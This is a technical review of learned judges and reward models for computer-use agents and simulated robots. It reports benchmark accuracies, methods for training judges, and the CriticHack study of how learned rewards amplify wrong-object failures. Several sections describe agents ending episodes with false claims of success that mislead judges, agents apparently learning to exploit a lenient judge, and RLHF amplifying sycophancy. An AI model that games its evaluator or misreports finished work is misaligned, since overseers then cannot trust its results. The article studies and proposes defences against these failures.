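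Screenshots may not show whether an agent succeeded. In one *CUARewardBench* example, an agent compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, as instructed, but no screenshot showed the file size, so the judge could not confirm the success. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes two remedies. ProRe sends an agent into the live environment to look for evidence, and SmartSnap trains the working agent to collect screenshots that prove its success. SmartSnap's approach seems riskier, because the agent being rewarded also chooses the evidence.

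Episodes can also be very long, running to hundreds of steps in *OSWorld-Pro* (September 2026). A request containing all the screenshots from one episode could reach 500 megabytes, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled such requests as judges. Showing the judge only the last few screenshots makes the request smaller, but then the judge can't check what happened earlier.

The record often also includes text written by the agent. Before each action, the agent writes what it sees and what it plans to do, and at the end it usually states that it has finished. This text can give a judge information that is missing from the screenshots, but it can also be false.

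In October 2025, even the better open judges made many mistakes. *CUARewardBench* tested seven open models on 272 human-labelled episodes from OSWorld, a set of tasks on an Ubuntu desktop. The most accurate, GLM-4.5V, was right 80 percent of the time with a strict prompt and 82 percent with a more lenient one. The paper examined 53 of GLM-4.5V's errors and attributed 19 to faulty reasoning, 16 to misreading the screen and 9 to misunderstanding the agent's actions. Most of the rest came from a lack of knowledge about the software. For example, the model failed to distinguish Ubuntu's setting for enlarging text from its setting for magnifying the whole screen.

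The team got more reliable verdicts by counting only those on which three judge set-ups all agreed. About 90 percent of these acceptances and 93 percent of these rejections were correct. However, the figures imply that the set-ups disagreed on about a third of the episodes, which therefore got no verdict. The team didn't train an agent this way, and warns that the discarded episodes may include some of the most useful ones.

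### ExeVRM: judging from the screen alone

ExeVRM, released in March 2026, uses only the instruction and a video of the screen, not the agent's own account, to predict whether the agent succeeded (Song, Zhang and colleagues, *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, 2026). It can therefore judge agents that click, write code or call other programs, as long as the results appear on the screen. ExeVRM is a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL model with four or eight billion parameters.

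The video consists of the screenshots that follow each action. In the tests it had up to 100 frames, each 720 pixels high. Small text needs high resolution, but without any reduction, long episodes at this size did not fit into the 80 gigabytes of memory on one of the team's processors. Since much of a screen is empty or stays the same from one step to the next, two filters remove image vectors before they reach the language model:

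- **The spatial filter** links neighbouring patches of a frame if the distance between their vectors is below 0.3. It removes every linked region of more than 40 patches, such as a plain desktop background.
- **The temporal filter** compares each patch with the last version it kept from the same position. It removes the new patch if the cosine similarity between the two vectors is above 0.9999.

The language model receives only the patches that pass both filters. If the agent opens a menu at step 12 and leaves it open at step 13, the patches that show the menu pass the temporal filter only at step 12, when they change. The filter compares each patch with the last version it kept, rather than with the previous frame, so it can detect a gradual change even when the difference between consecutive frames is small.

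With 50 frames, training took about 50 gibibytes of memory with both filters, 56 with only the spatial one and 68 with only the temporal one. The spatial filter is riskier, since the smaller model was 80.3 percent accurate with the temporal filter alone, 77.6 percent with the spatial filter alone and 80.1 percent with both. Song and colleagues suspect that the spatial filter sometimes discards faint but decisive details. It might also discard evidence that consists of an empty area, such as the blank page left after the instruction "delete all the text in this document".

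With the filters on, increasing the frame height from 360 to 720 pixels raised the larger model's accuracy from 81.5 to 84.7 percent. The smaller model's accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points, or about six of the 789 test episodes.

The training data, ExeVR-53k, combines about 23,000 human demonstrations, 7,000 episodes from the ScaleCUA collection, and 23,000 attempts by 30 agents at 361 OSWorld tasks. OSWorld's scripts passed only 32 percent of the agents' attempts, so this part contains more than 15,000 real failures. The other two sources contain mostly successes. To make negative examples from some of these, GPT-5.2 took part of a successful episode and wrote a new instruction that made sense on the same screen but that the episode did not fulfil. For instance, if the video shows someone changing the font size, the new instruction might be to widen the line spacing. GPT-5.2 also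 gave a reason and the step at which the mismatch first became visible, and people checked the results. RoboReward changes instructions in much the same way but has far fewer real failures.

These are the accuracies on test episodes that the team had kept out of training:

| Test episodes | ExeVRM 8B | Seed-2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL 8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents on Ubuntu | 82.5% | 85.1% | 82.5% | 71.4% |
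| People on Ubuntu | 84.0% | 77.2% | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Mac and Windows | 89.0% | 81.0% | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| Android | 83.5% | 78.0% | 74.5% | 64.5% |
| All | 84.7% | 80.3% | 75.0% | 67.7% |

ExeVRM beats the general models overall, but not on the agents' own attempts, the row where the failures are real. In the other three rows, most of the failures are successful episodes with altered instructions, made by the same process as the training examples. The agents' row covers only ten tasks, too few to tell which model is better. But ExeVRM scored 11 points higher on that row than the model it started from, which shows that training helped with real failures.

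### Episodes that end with a false claim of success

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader test of judges. It contains 1,019 episodes of up to 100 steps, in which agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models worked on the web, Windows, Ubuntu and Android. Three people labelled each episode separately. They agreed on 75 percent of the episodes, and two senior reviewers decided the rest together. The final labels were 440 successes and 579 failures.

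The team then tested 27 VLMs as judges. Each received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's thoughts and actions. The team also selected 284 especially hard cases, mostly from the episodes on which the human labellers had disagreed. About 70 percent of these are failures. The table shows five of the judges:

| Judge | Accuracy, all episodes | Accuracy, hard cases | Hard failures rejected | Hard successes accepted |
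|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 57.0% | 44.4% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 77.3% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 1.5% | 98.8% |

The average judge was right on 52 percent of the hard cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but a judge that rejected everything would have had the same accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 is still far more useful than such a judge because it also recognised 70 percent of the successes, as the last two columns show. The hard cases were chosen for their difficulty, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a judge fails on ordinary episodes.

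In two thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task, and this was the most common error for every judge. In one example, the agent's account included a required "git status" command that never appeared in the terminal. Several judges accepted such episodes because the written record reads like that of a completed task.

Sun and colleagues compared eight judges with OSWorld's scripts. In 88 percent of the disagreements, the judge accepted an episode that the script rejected. Agreement with the scripts fell from 76 to 57 percent for episodes longer than 16 steps. The scripts also make mistakes, so some of the judges' acceptances may have been correct.

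The ranking dates from July 2026 and doesn't include GPT-5.6, which *OSWorld-Pro* used as a judge two months later. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (August 2026) tested older models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest models may therefore be better judges than those tested.

### What a judge loses when the agent's text is hidden

If false claims mislead judges, an obvious remedy is to hide the agent's text. Sun and colleagues measured part of what this would cost by changing the input and comparing the new verdicts with the original ones:

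| Change to the input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts and actions | 7.2 points | 22.7% |
| Remove thoughts, keep actions | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| Use fewer or different screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |

Rerunning a judge on the same input, with some randomness in its output, changed 6 to 9 percent of verdicts. Changing the screenshots therefore had no more effect than chance, while removing the agent's text had a much larger effect. The team concludes that verdicts depend more on the agent's text than on the screenshots.

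The team removed all the text in one test but never removed the final screenshot, so the comparison is somewhat uneven. The results show that extra screenshots add little once a judge has the text and the final screen, but not how well a judge would do without any screenshots.

Hiding the text from the judge removes useful evidence. On the web, accuracy fell by several times the average amount, because the last few screenshots often don't show what the agent typed earlier. If the instruction asks a question, the agent may answer only in the text, so the judge has no answer to check.

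Hiding only the thoughts lowers accuracy much less. Every changed verdict either corrects a mistake or introduces one, so if 11.6 percent of verdicts change and accuracy falls by 1.8 points, about 4.9 percent of verdicts become right and 6.7 percent become wrong. Some of these changes would have happened by chance. The team reports only the overall accuracy for this test, so it's unclear how many of the corrections were false successes that the judge now rejected.

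Even a judge that never sees the agent's text can be too lenient. On the Android episodes, ExeVRM's results imply that it accepted 28 percent of the failures. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, found another cause of leniency. They tested a judge on 123 episodes in which one screenshot was enough to determine the outcome, and always showed it that screenshot. As they added more screenshots from the same episode, the share of the judge's acceptances that were correct fell from 56 to 45 percent. Adding meaningless images did not have this effect, so the competing content caused the decline, not the input's length. The experiment used only one judge, built on Qwen3-VL-8B.

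SeekJudge keeps the agent's actions but replaces the agent's account of what happened with a written history based on the screenshots. For each step, a VLM compares the screenshots before and after the action, describes what changed, and identifies which button or field the agent clicked. A second stage reads this history and can query individual screenshots, in up to eight rounds, before it gives a verdict. In a test with larger models and without these queries, removing the descriptions of what changed lowered the score by 5.5 points on a scale of 100. The descriptions can also contain errors.

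Clearer criteria can also make the judge more accurate. Xiong and colleagues give it a checklist for the type of task and up to two further checks taken from the instruction, such as the exact setting to change. This raised average accuracy across eight VLMs on 1,409 episodes from 85.0 percent with a generic prompt to 86.7 percent. An agent trained on the resulting verdicts improved its success rate by 4.2 points.

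### OS-Shepherd: training a cheaper judge to be stricter

Reliable judges are expensive to use in training. A single pass over the 1,019 OSReward episodes cost $86 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $45 with GPT-5.5, and even a modest training run may need 50,000 verdicts. Sun and colleagues therefore trained two open models, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, starting from Qwen3.5 models.

Several strong VLMs labelled the training data by judging a large collection of other episodes. The team kept an episode only if the judges agreed almost unanimously and none of the strongest dissented. This produced about 97,000 examples, each with a verdict and written reasoning for the new model to imitate. The method avoids human labelling, but it can't remove mistakes that all the judges share, so a failed episode that they all judge successful enters the data as a success. This is a real concern because the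 team found that judges tended to fail on the same hard episodes.

A second stage of training targeted false successes. The team sampled several answers from the new model for each episode and found about 3,100 episodes that it usually misjudged but sometimes got right. Most of these were false successes. The team then trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, and 0 for a badly formatted answer.

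| Model | Accuracy, all episodes | Accuracy, hard cases | Hard failures rejected | Hard successes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.7% | 39.4% | 14.1% | 97.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 60.2% | 57.6% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 82.2% | 51.1% | 36.9% | 83.7% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 62.7% | 60.1% | 68.6% |

The smaller model's accuracy on the hard cases rose by 21 points, but much of this came from being stricter on a set of mostly failures. If successes and failures counted equally, the gain would be 6 points. Greater strictness is still useful because false positives harm training, but OS-Shepherd-9B now rejects a third of the hard successes.

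Judging the full set with OS-Shepherd-9B costs $1.36. The team estimates that the 51,200 verdicts in a training run would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, compared with $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

Wan and colleagues tested OS-Shepherd-9B on 278 difficult episodes of their own. Its F1 score, which combines the share of accepted episodes that were successes with the share of successes that were accepted, was 68.4. SeekJudge's own nine-billion-parameter model scored 74.2, GPT-5.5 running as an agent that could examine the record scored 77.9, and a human expert scored 82.2. OS-Shepherd-9B did about as well as an existing judge built on GPT-5-mini, so it is cheap for its accuracy, but it doesn't match the best judges.

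### Evidence that agents learn to exploit a judge

A judge that accepts false successes could teach an agent to stop early and claim it has finished. The published results for ExeVRM and OS-Shepherd come from tests on stored episodes, which can't show whether this happens.

Wan and colleagues did train agents, on OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress and the operating system itself. Each training attempt received two verdicts. The judge's verdict determined the reward, while OSWorld's script provided a separate check that the agent was not trained on. The table shows how much the two pass rates rose over 75 training steps, or about 4,800 attempts in each of the three areas, for agents that started from Qwen3-VL-8B:

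| Judge that gave the reward | Rise in the judge's pass rate | Rise in the script's pass rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points | 25.0 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points | 4.2 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 5.0 points | 2.9 points |

At the start of training, CUAJudge, which takes many screenshots as input at once, passed 7.4 points fewer attempts than the scripts did, but by the end it passed 17.7 points more. The judge had not changed, so the agents must have moved towards behaviour that CUAJudge accepts and the scripts reject. This shift is much stronger evidence of reward hacking than an error rate on stored episodes, even though success according to the scripts still rose a little.

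Part of the difference could be real successes that the scripts missed. When people re-examined 71 episodes on which a GPT-5.5 judge and the scripts disagreed, without knowing which had given each verdict, they agreed with the judge 48 times. But such mistakes by the scripts would have to become far more common during training to explain CUAJudge's results. The pass rates also don't show whether the agents falsely claimed success or learned to stop on screens that only looked finished.

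SeekJudge's smaller difference also needs some caution, because before training the team had adjusted its scoring on about 1,000 attempts at tasks from the same three areas, labeled by the same scripts. This probably helped it agree with the scripts. In one test without that adjustment, the agent still did better on unseen tasks than one trained on the scripts (36.5 against 30.4 percent).

Across all three areas and two starting models, agents trained on SeekJudge had a success rate 3.3 points higher on unseen tasks than agents trained on the scripts. The script-trained agents did better on the tasks they had practised, which suggests that agents can overfit handwritten checks too. Each area had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks, so SeekJudge's advantage may not extend to a wider range of software.

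## CriticHack: how training turns scoring errors into wrong behaviour

Pass rates rose for agents trained on CUAJudge's verdicts, but those rates don't show what the agents had learned to do. *CriticHack*, an experiment from October 2026, answers that question for robots. It used a simulator that records which objects the robot moves, which made it possible to track one mistake, the wrong-object failure, through training. Learned rewards made this mistake much more common, while the robots also got better at the intended task.

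### Two tasks and a true signal for comparison

In the drawer task, a simulated robot arm has to "open the middle drawer" of a cabinet whose upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 millimetres open. It is a wrong-object failure if the middle drawer falls short of that and the upper drawer opens more than 20 millimetres further. In the stacking task, the robot has to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, is nearby, and stacking it instead is the wrong-object failure. All other failures count as "other", and in most of them the robot achieves very little.

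The robots used diffusion policies trained on demonstrations of a single task. The team then trained all 252 million parameters of the network that refines random noise into movements, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Each training run took 40 rounds of 126 attempts. The team tested every drawer policy on the same 512 starting conditions before and after this training, and took the outcomes from the simulator's internal state, which the reward models never receive.

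Robometer, which predicts progress, success and preference with one network, provided its success probability for the last of eight frames. RoboReward-8B, a VLM trained to grade whole episodes, provided its expected grade, rescaled to between 0 and 1. For comparison, the team trained other policies on the simulator's true signal, which is how far the middle drawer has opened, from 0 (closed) to 1 (54 millimetres or more). Everything else stayed the same, so a consistent difference in results must come from the reward.

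The starting policy succeeded in 17.2 percent of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent. Training changed these rates as follows, in percentage points:

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6-point rise with the true signal is well within the margin of error of ±3.6 points. But the difference between Robometer and the true signal is very unlikely to be luck. The team later added three runs with each reward, bringing the total to eight each, and every Robometer run increased wrong-object failures by more than any run on the true signal did. If the two rewards had the same effect, a split this clean would appear in about 2 of 10,000 experiments.

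These figures understate the problem because an attempt that opens both drawers counts as a success. Success rose by 10.0 points over the eight Robometer runs, and about half of this rise came from attempts that also opened the upper drawer by more than 20 millimetres. With the true signal, such attempts made up about a quarter of the rise.

The team repeated the experiment with a different drawer layout and a starting policy that had already been trained on both reward models. Training with Robometer again raised both success (by 8.4 points) and wrong-object failures (by 3.8 points), while training with the true signal raised only success.

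### Why the wrong drawer scored so well

In Liang and colleagues' own robot training, Robometer never counted a failure as a success. *CriticHack* tried the same reward rules on the drawer task. These rules penalise every step and end the episode once the success probability exceeds 0.6. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points, about as much as before.

A separate set of drawer attempts shows why these rules didn't help. Robometer's success probability passed 0.6 in 89 percent of wrong-object failures but in only 73 percent of successes. It also did so earlier in the wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 in the successes. Under these rules, opening the wrong drawer avoids more of the penalties than opening the right one.

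The objects may explain the difference between the two experiments. Liang and colleagues' robot had to pick out a bowl among objects of other kinds, whereas the drawers of a cabinet look alike and differ mainly in position. To test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names, the team rescored 3,584 recorded attempts and changed only the instruction:

| Instruction | Attempts that succeeded with the middle drawer | Attempts that opened the upper drawer instead |
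|---|---|---|
| "open the middle drawer" | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| "open the top drawer" | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| "pick up the cup" | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The scores fall sharply when the instruction describes another kind of task, but naming the top drawer doesn't raise the scores of attempts that opened it. RoboReward-8B made the same error. With the instruction "open the top drawer", its grades averaged 4.91 for attempts that opened the middle drawer and 4.83 for those that opened the top one.

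Tests with mismatched instructions miss this error if the two tasks differ in more than the object.

### The same mistake on a real robot

The team then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, in front of a cabinet that matched the simulated one in size and position. The policies had no further training on the robot. For each reward, the team tested three policies 40 times each, and it ran the starting policy 120 times:

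| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Wrong-object failures were 14.2 points more frequent among policies trained with Robometer than among those trained on the true signal, with a 95 percent interval from about 4 to 25. The team had chosen this as the main comparison before the first trial. Each of the three Robometer policies opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three policies trained on the true signal.

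The evidence about success is weaker. The Robometer policies' success rate was 6.7 points higher than the starting policy's, but the margin of error is 9.2 points, so the real trials alone don't establish that these policies improved at the task.

### Why two common checks passed

Engineers commonly check whether a reward model can separate successes from failures in stored episodes, and whether the policy succeeds more often as training proceeds. *RoboReward* supports the first check, because it found that more accurate versions of a reward model trained better policies. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

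A standard measure for the first check is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer reached 0.850, which looks good. Splitting the failures into two groups gives a different picture:

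| Successes compared with | Number of failures | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-object failures | 72 | 0.539 |
| Other failures | 352 | 0.914 |
| All failures | 424 | 0.850 |

The overall figure is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of failures in each group:

(72 × 0.539 + 352 × 0.914) / 424 = 0.850

Wrong-object failures make up only 17 percent of all failures, so they have little effect on the overall AUROC. Even if every one of them had scored higher than every success, the overall AUROC would still have been 0.76. On the second drawer layout, Robometer scored wrong-object failures above successes more often than not. Across all attempts there by the starting and trained policies, the AUROC was 0.372 for successes against wrong-object failures, but 0.813 for successes against all failures.

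An untrained policy produces many attempts in which the robot barely moves a drawer. These failures are easy to recognise, so a weak policy can make a reward model look more accurate than it is on the distinctions that matter later.

The success rate rose steadily, hiding the increase in wrong-object failures, because most of the new wrong-object failures replaced other failures rather than successes. For the second layout, the team compared outcomes from the same starting conditions before and after training. In 2,560 such pairs, 302 other failures became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, while 50 wrong-object failures became successes.

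### Which kinds of behaviour grow

A short calculation explains why both outcomes grew together. It uses a common form of training in which the policy pays a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Let τ stand for one whole attempt, r(τ) for its score, π₀ for the starting policy and π for the trained one. Training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(τ)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the trained policy's attempts. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)) over those attempts. It is 0 when the two policies behave identically and grows as their behaviour diverges. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a larger β means weaker optimisation.

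Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that this problem has an exact solution:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy therefore takes the starting policy's attempts and multiplies the probability of each by a factor that grows with its score. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole attempts by an agent. Substituting the formula for π* into the objective turns it into

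β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The second is never positive, and it reaches 0 only when π equals π*, so π* must be the best policy.

Now group the attempts by outcome. An outcome c that had probability p₀(c) at the start ends up with

p(c) = p₀(c) × (average of exp(r/β) within c) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the formula simplifies to

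p(c) ≈ p₀(c) × [1 + (mean score of c − overall mean score) / β]

So under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean. Wrong-object failures can become more common even when successes score higher, because both may score far above all other outcomes.

On the drawer task, Robometer's mean scores were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. Suppose, as a simplification, that all attempts with the same outcome get the same score, and take β = 0.5:

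| Outcome | Starting share | Score | exp(score/β) | Share × factor | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.619 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.478 | 23.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.985 | 47.3% |

Dividing each product by their total, 2.08, gives the new shares. The shares of successes and wrong-object failures both grow by well over half, while the share of other failures shrinks. If the wrong-object failures had scored 0.18 like the other failures, their share would have fallen to about 11 percent.

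Scores actually vary within each outcome, so the team also applied the formula to the 512 individual attempts, setting β so that the average score rose as much as it had in training. The formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight Robometer runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2 points.

The formula predicts the right direction but underestimates the wrong-object failures. This is expected because it only accounts for changes in how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur, while training can also create new ones. PPO also limited the size of each update here and didn't penalise the total distance from the starting policy, so the formula describes a somewhat different kind of training.

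The same condition appears in work on language models. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study why training on human preferences can make a model agree more often with a user's false beliefs. They prove that weak optimisation increases such agreement if answers that agree score higher on average than answers that correct the user. Their experiments tested whether this score gap predicts how behaviour shifts, whereas *CriticHack* made most of its predictions before it trained the robots.

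### When stronger optimisation makes success fall

The comparison of means holds only for weak optimisation. As β shrinks, the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores. With no penalty, as Korbak and colleagues point out, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scoring attempts, so its behaviour depends on which outcome those attempts lead to.

The second drawer layout is a good example because wrong-object failures scored higher than successes there, 0.70 against 0.63 on average. The overall mean was 0.34, which puts the other failures at about 0.13. With the same simplification as before, the shares change like this:

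| Optimisation | Success | Wrong-object failures | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 23.0% | 16.6% | 60.4% |
| β = 0.5 | 35.8% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 40.5% | 58.8% | 0.7% |
| β = 0.02 | 4.0% | 96.0% | 0.0% |

Success rises at first because training has many low-scoring failures to replace. Once those are gone, wrong-object failures can become more common only by replacing successes, and the success rate collapses. Someone who stopped training at β = 0.1 would report that success had nearly doubled.

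Real scores overlap, so average scores alone don't determine which outcome strong optimisation will favour. Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare answers with extremely high scores can reverse the direction that the averages predict. For the second drawer layout, 13 of the 16 highest-scoring attempts were wrong-object failures.

The main training runs didn't go far enough for success to fall, but a simpler version of the experiment did. The team froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector, which picks one of 24 fixed noise sequences to feed it. With so few choices, training can quickly concentrate on the sequences that score best. Two drawer runs with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares attempts in small groups, gave these results in 64 test attempts each:

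| Run | Robometer score | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 → 0.79 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 |
| 2 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 |

Selectors trained on the true signal reached 54 and 58 successes, which shows that good sequences were available. Here, checking the success rate would have revealed the problem.

The simpler setup also let the team test the formula more widely, by training 20 selectors across both tasks with either Robometer or LIV, a model that scores how well the final image matches the instruction. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 20 runs, but in none of the six that used LIV on the drawer task, so the effect depends on the combination of reward model and task.

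Across 26 settings, the formula's predicted changes in wrong-object failures had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the measured changes. The team chose β to match the rise in score that each run had reached, so this comparison tests whether the formula predicts the right mix of outcomes for a given rise, not whether it predicts how large the rise will be.

### Predictions for the stacking task

The team used the stacking task to make predictions before training. It first found that the starting policy chose a cube mostly by position. When the team swapped the two cubes, the policy largely kept picking up the cube in the usual place, so it often stacked the decoy instead of the target.

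In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt. But in the stacking task, a policy that chooses by position mainly replaces stacks of one cube with stacks of the other, so the relevant comparison is between the scores of decoy stacks and target stacks.

With a near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube in the second of the two positions, whether that cube was the target or the decoy. The team therefore predicted that training would increase decoy stacks when the decoy stood in the second position and eliminate them when the target stood there. In a third set of runs, the target stood in the first position and training mixed near-red and blue decoys. The team predicted no increase in decoy stacks for these runs, because Robometer gave blue stacks such low scores that the average for decoy stacks fell below the average for target stacks.

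| Placement | Mean score, decoy stacks | Mean score, target stacks | Prediction | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, near-red or blue decoy | 0.45 | 0.67 | No increase | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions held, in three training runs each. In the placement with the predicted increase, training on the true signal removed the decoy stacks altogether. In the other two, training with Robometer raised success to 88 and 84 percent. The reward model, robot and instruction were the same throughout, so the positions of two cubes determined whether training produced a good policy or a very bad one.

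The third placement is the most demanding test. Considered alone, the near-red decoy should have become more common even there, since its stacks scored 0.67. The team expected it to become less common because the policy had to choose one position for both colours, and the low scores for blue stacks would determine that choice. Decoy stacks did disappear for both colours.

### A check before training

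These results suggest a test that engineers can run before they train a policy:

1. Let the starting policy attempt the task, once for each test condition.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward model if the wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

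The check takes 120 to 512 attempts, while one training run takes 5,040. A simulator can supply the labels, or a person can label a real robot's attempts by watching the videos. The team also applied the check to recordings of the real robot's starting policy. Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall, so the check would have raised a warning there too.

The check was right in all nine experiments that trained the full policy. "Excess" is the rise in wrong-object failures with the learned reward minus the rise with the true signal, in percentage points. The team designed the re-rendering repair after finding the cause of the problem.

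| Experiment | Wrong-object score | Score it must not exceed | Warning | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | 9.7 |
| Drawer, Robometer with step penalties | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | 9.2 |
| Second drawer layout, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | 5.3 |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | 68.8 |
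| Stacking, target second, near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.73 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, target first, both decoys | 0.45 | 0.67 | No | 0.0 |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | 0.0 |

The team made seven of these nine predictions before training. The exceptions are the two plain Robometer experiments on the drawer task, which had led the team to the rule. All nine predictions were correct, but they are weaker evidence than nine independent results would be because the experiments overlap. Four of the experiments use the same starting policy and the same 512 attempts.

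Step 4 also calls for judgement. In the stacking experiment with the target in the second position, decoy stacks scored 0.52, while all attempts together averaged 0.34. An engineer who applied the drawer version of the rule would have expected decoy stacks to increase, but they vanished. The team got this right because it already knew that the policy chooses by position. With a more complicated policy, it may be hard to tell which attempts a failure can replace.

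The check also covers only failures that someone has thought of and can label. It would not detect a robot that learns to open the correct drawer too violently, unless the engineer had made that a separate category.

Stopping training early is a poor response to a warning from the check, because it limits the improvement in success as well as the wrong-object failures. On the second drawer layout, the team tested the Robometer policies after every ten rounds. At successive tests, wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points, while success had risen by 1.1, 3.1, 6.2 and 8.4 points.

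### Putting the other objects back

A wrong-object failure gets a high score because the agent moves an object that the instruction doesn't name, so the team's fix is to remove that movement from the images. After each simulated attempt, the team takes the stored scene state for each of the eight frames, puts every unnamed object back where it started, and renders the images again. Robometer then scores the new images with the original instruction.

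Suppose the robot has pulled the upper drawer open. In the re-rendered images, the arm makes the same movements, but both the upper and middle drawers stay closed. On the starting policy's attempts, the mean score for wrong-object failures dropped from 0.61 to 0.19, while the mean for successes fell only from 0.64 to 0.61.

Success rose by 14.1 points for three drawer policies trained on this reward, about as much as with the true signal, while wrong-object failures rose by a negligible 1.9 points. In the stacking placement where Robometer had hurt performance so much, success rose from 19 to 82 percent and no decoy stacks remained. On the real robot, the re-rendered drawer policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of 120 trials, compared with 24.2 percent for the original Robometer policies. Their success rates were about the same. The team tested the re-rendered policies after the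 others rather than alternating between them, so a change in the setup could have affected the comparison.

Several simpler ideas failed:

- **Rendering again without moving anything back.** Decoy stacks still rose, from 26 to between 47 and 91 out of 128. The new rendering by itself therefore doesn't explain the improvement.
- **Giving no reward if any unnamed object moves.** The limit was one millimetre, and 85 of the starting policy's 88 successful drawer attempts had nudged another drawer further than that. Training on this rule cut the number of successes from 88 to 25.
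- **Subtracting the score for the wrong instruction.** The team scored each attempt under "open the middle drawer" and subtracted its score under "open the top drawer". Because Robometer hardly distinguishes the drawers, the result ranked wrong-object failures above successes about 80 percent of the time.

A small classifier trained on labelled outcomes also solved the problem. The team fitted it to 384 drawer attempts and used its success probability as the reward on the second layout. Success rose by 15.8 points and wrong-object failures didn't increase. Multiplying this probability by the score from Robometer, a large general model, gave no measurable further improvement. But the classifier is useless for any other task, and the purpose of a general reward model is to avoid collecting such labels.

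Re-rendering needs no outcome labels, but it needs a simulator during training. The method requires images of what the scene would have looked like if the upper drawer hadn't moved, and a real camera records only what happened. Robots that learn directly in the real world, like Liang and colleagues' arm with the bowl, therefore can't use the method in its current form. Once trained, the policy doesn't need the simulator, so the team could run it on the real robot.

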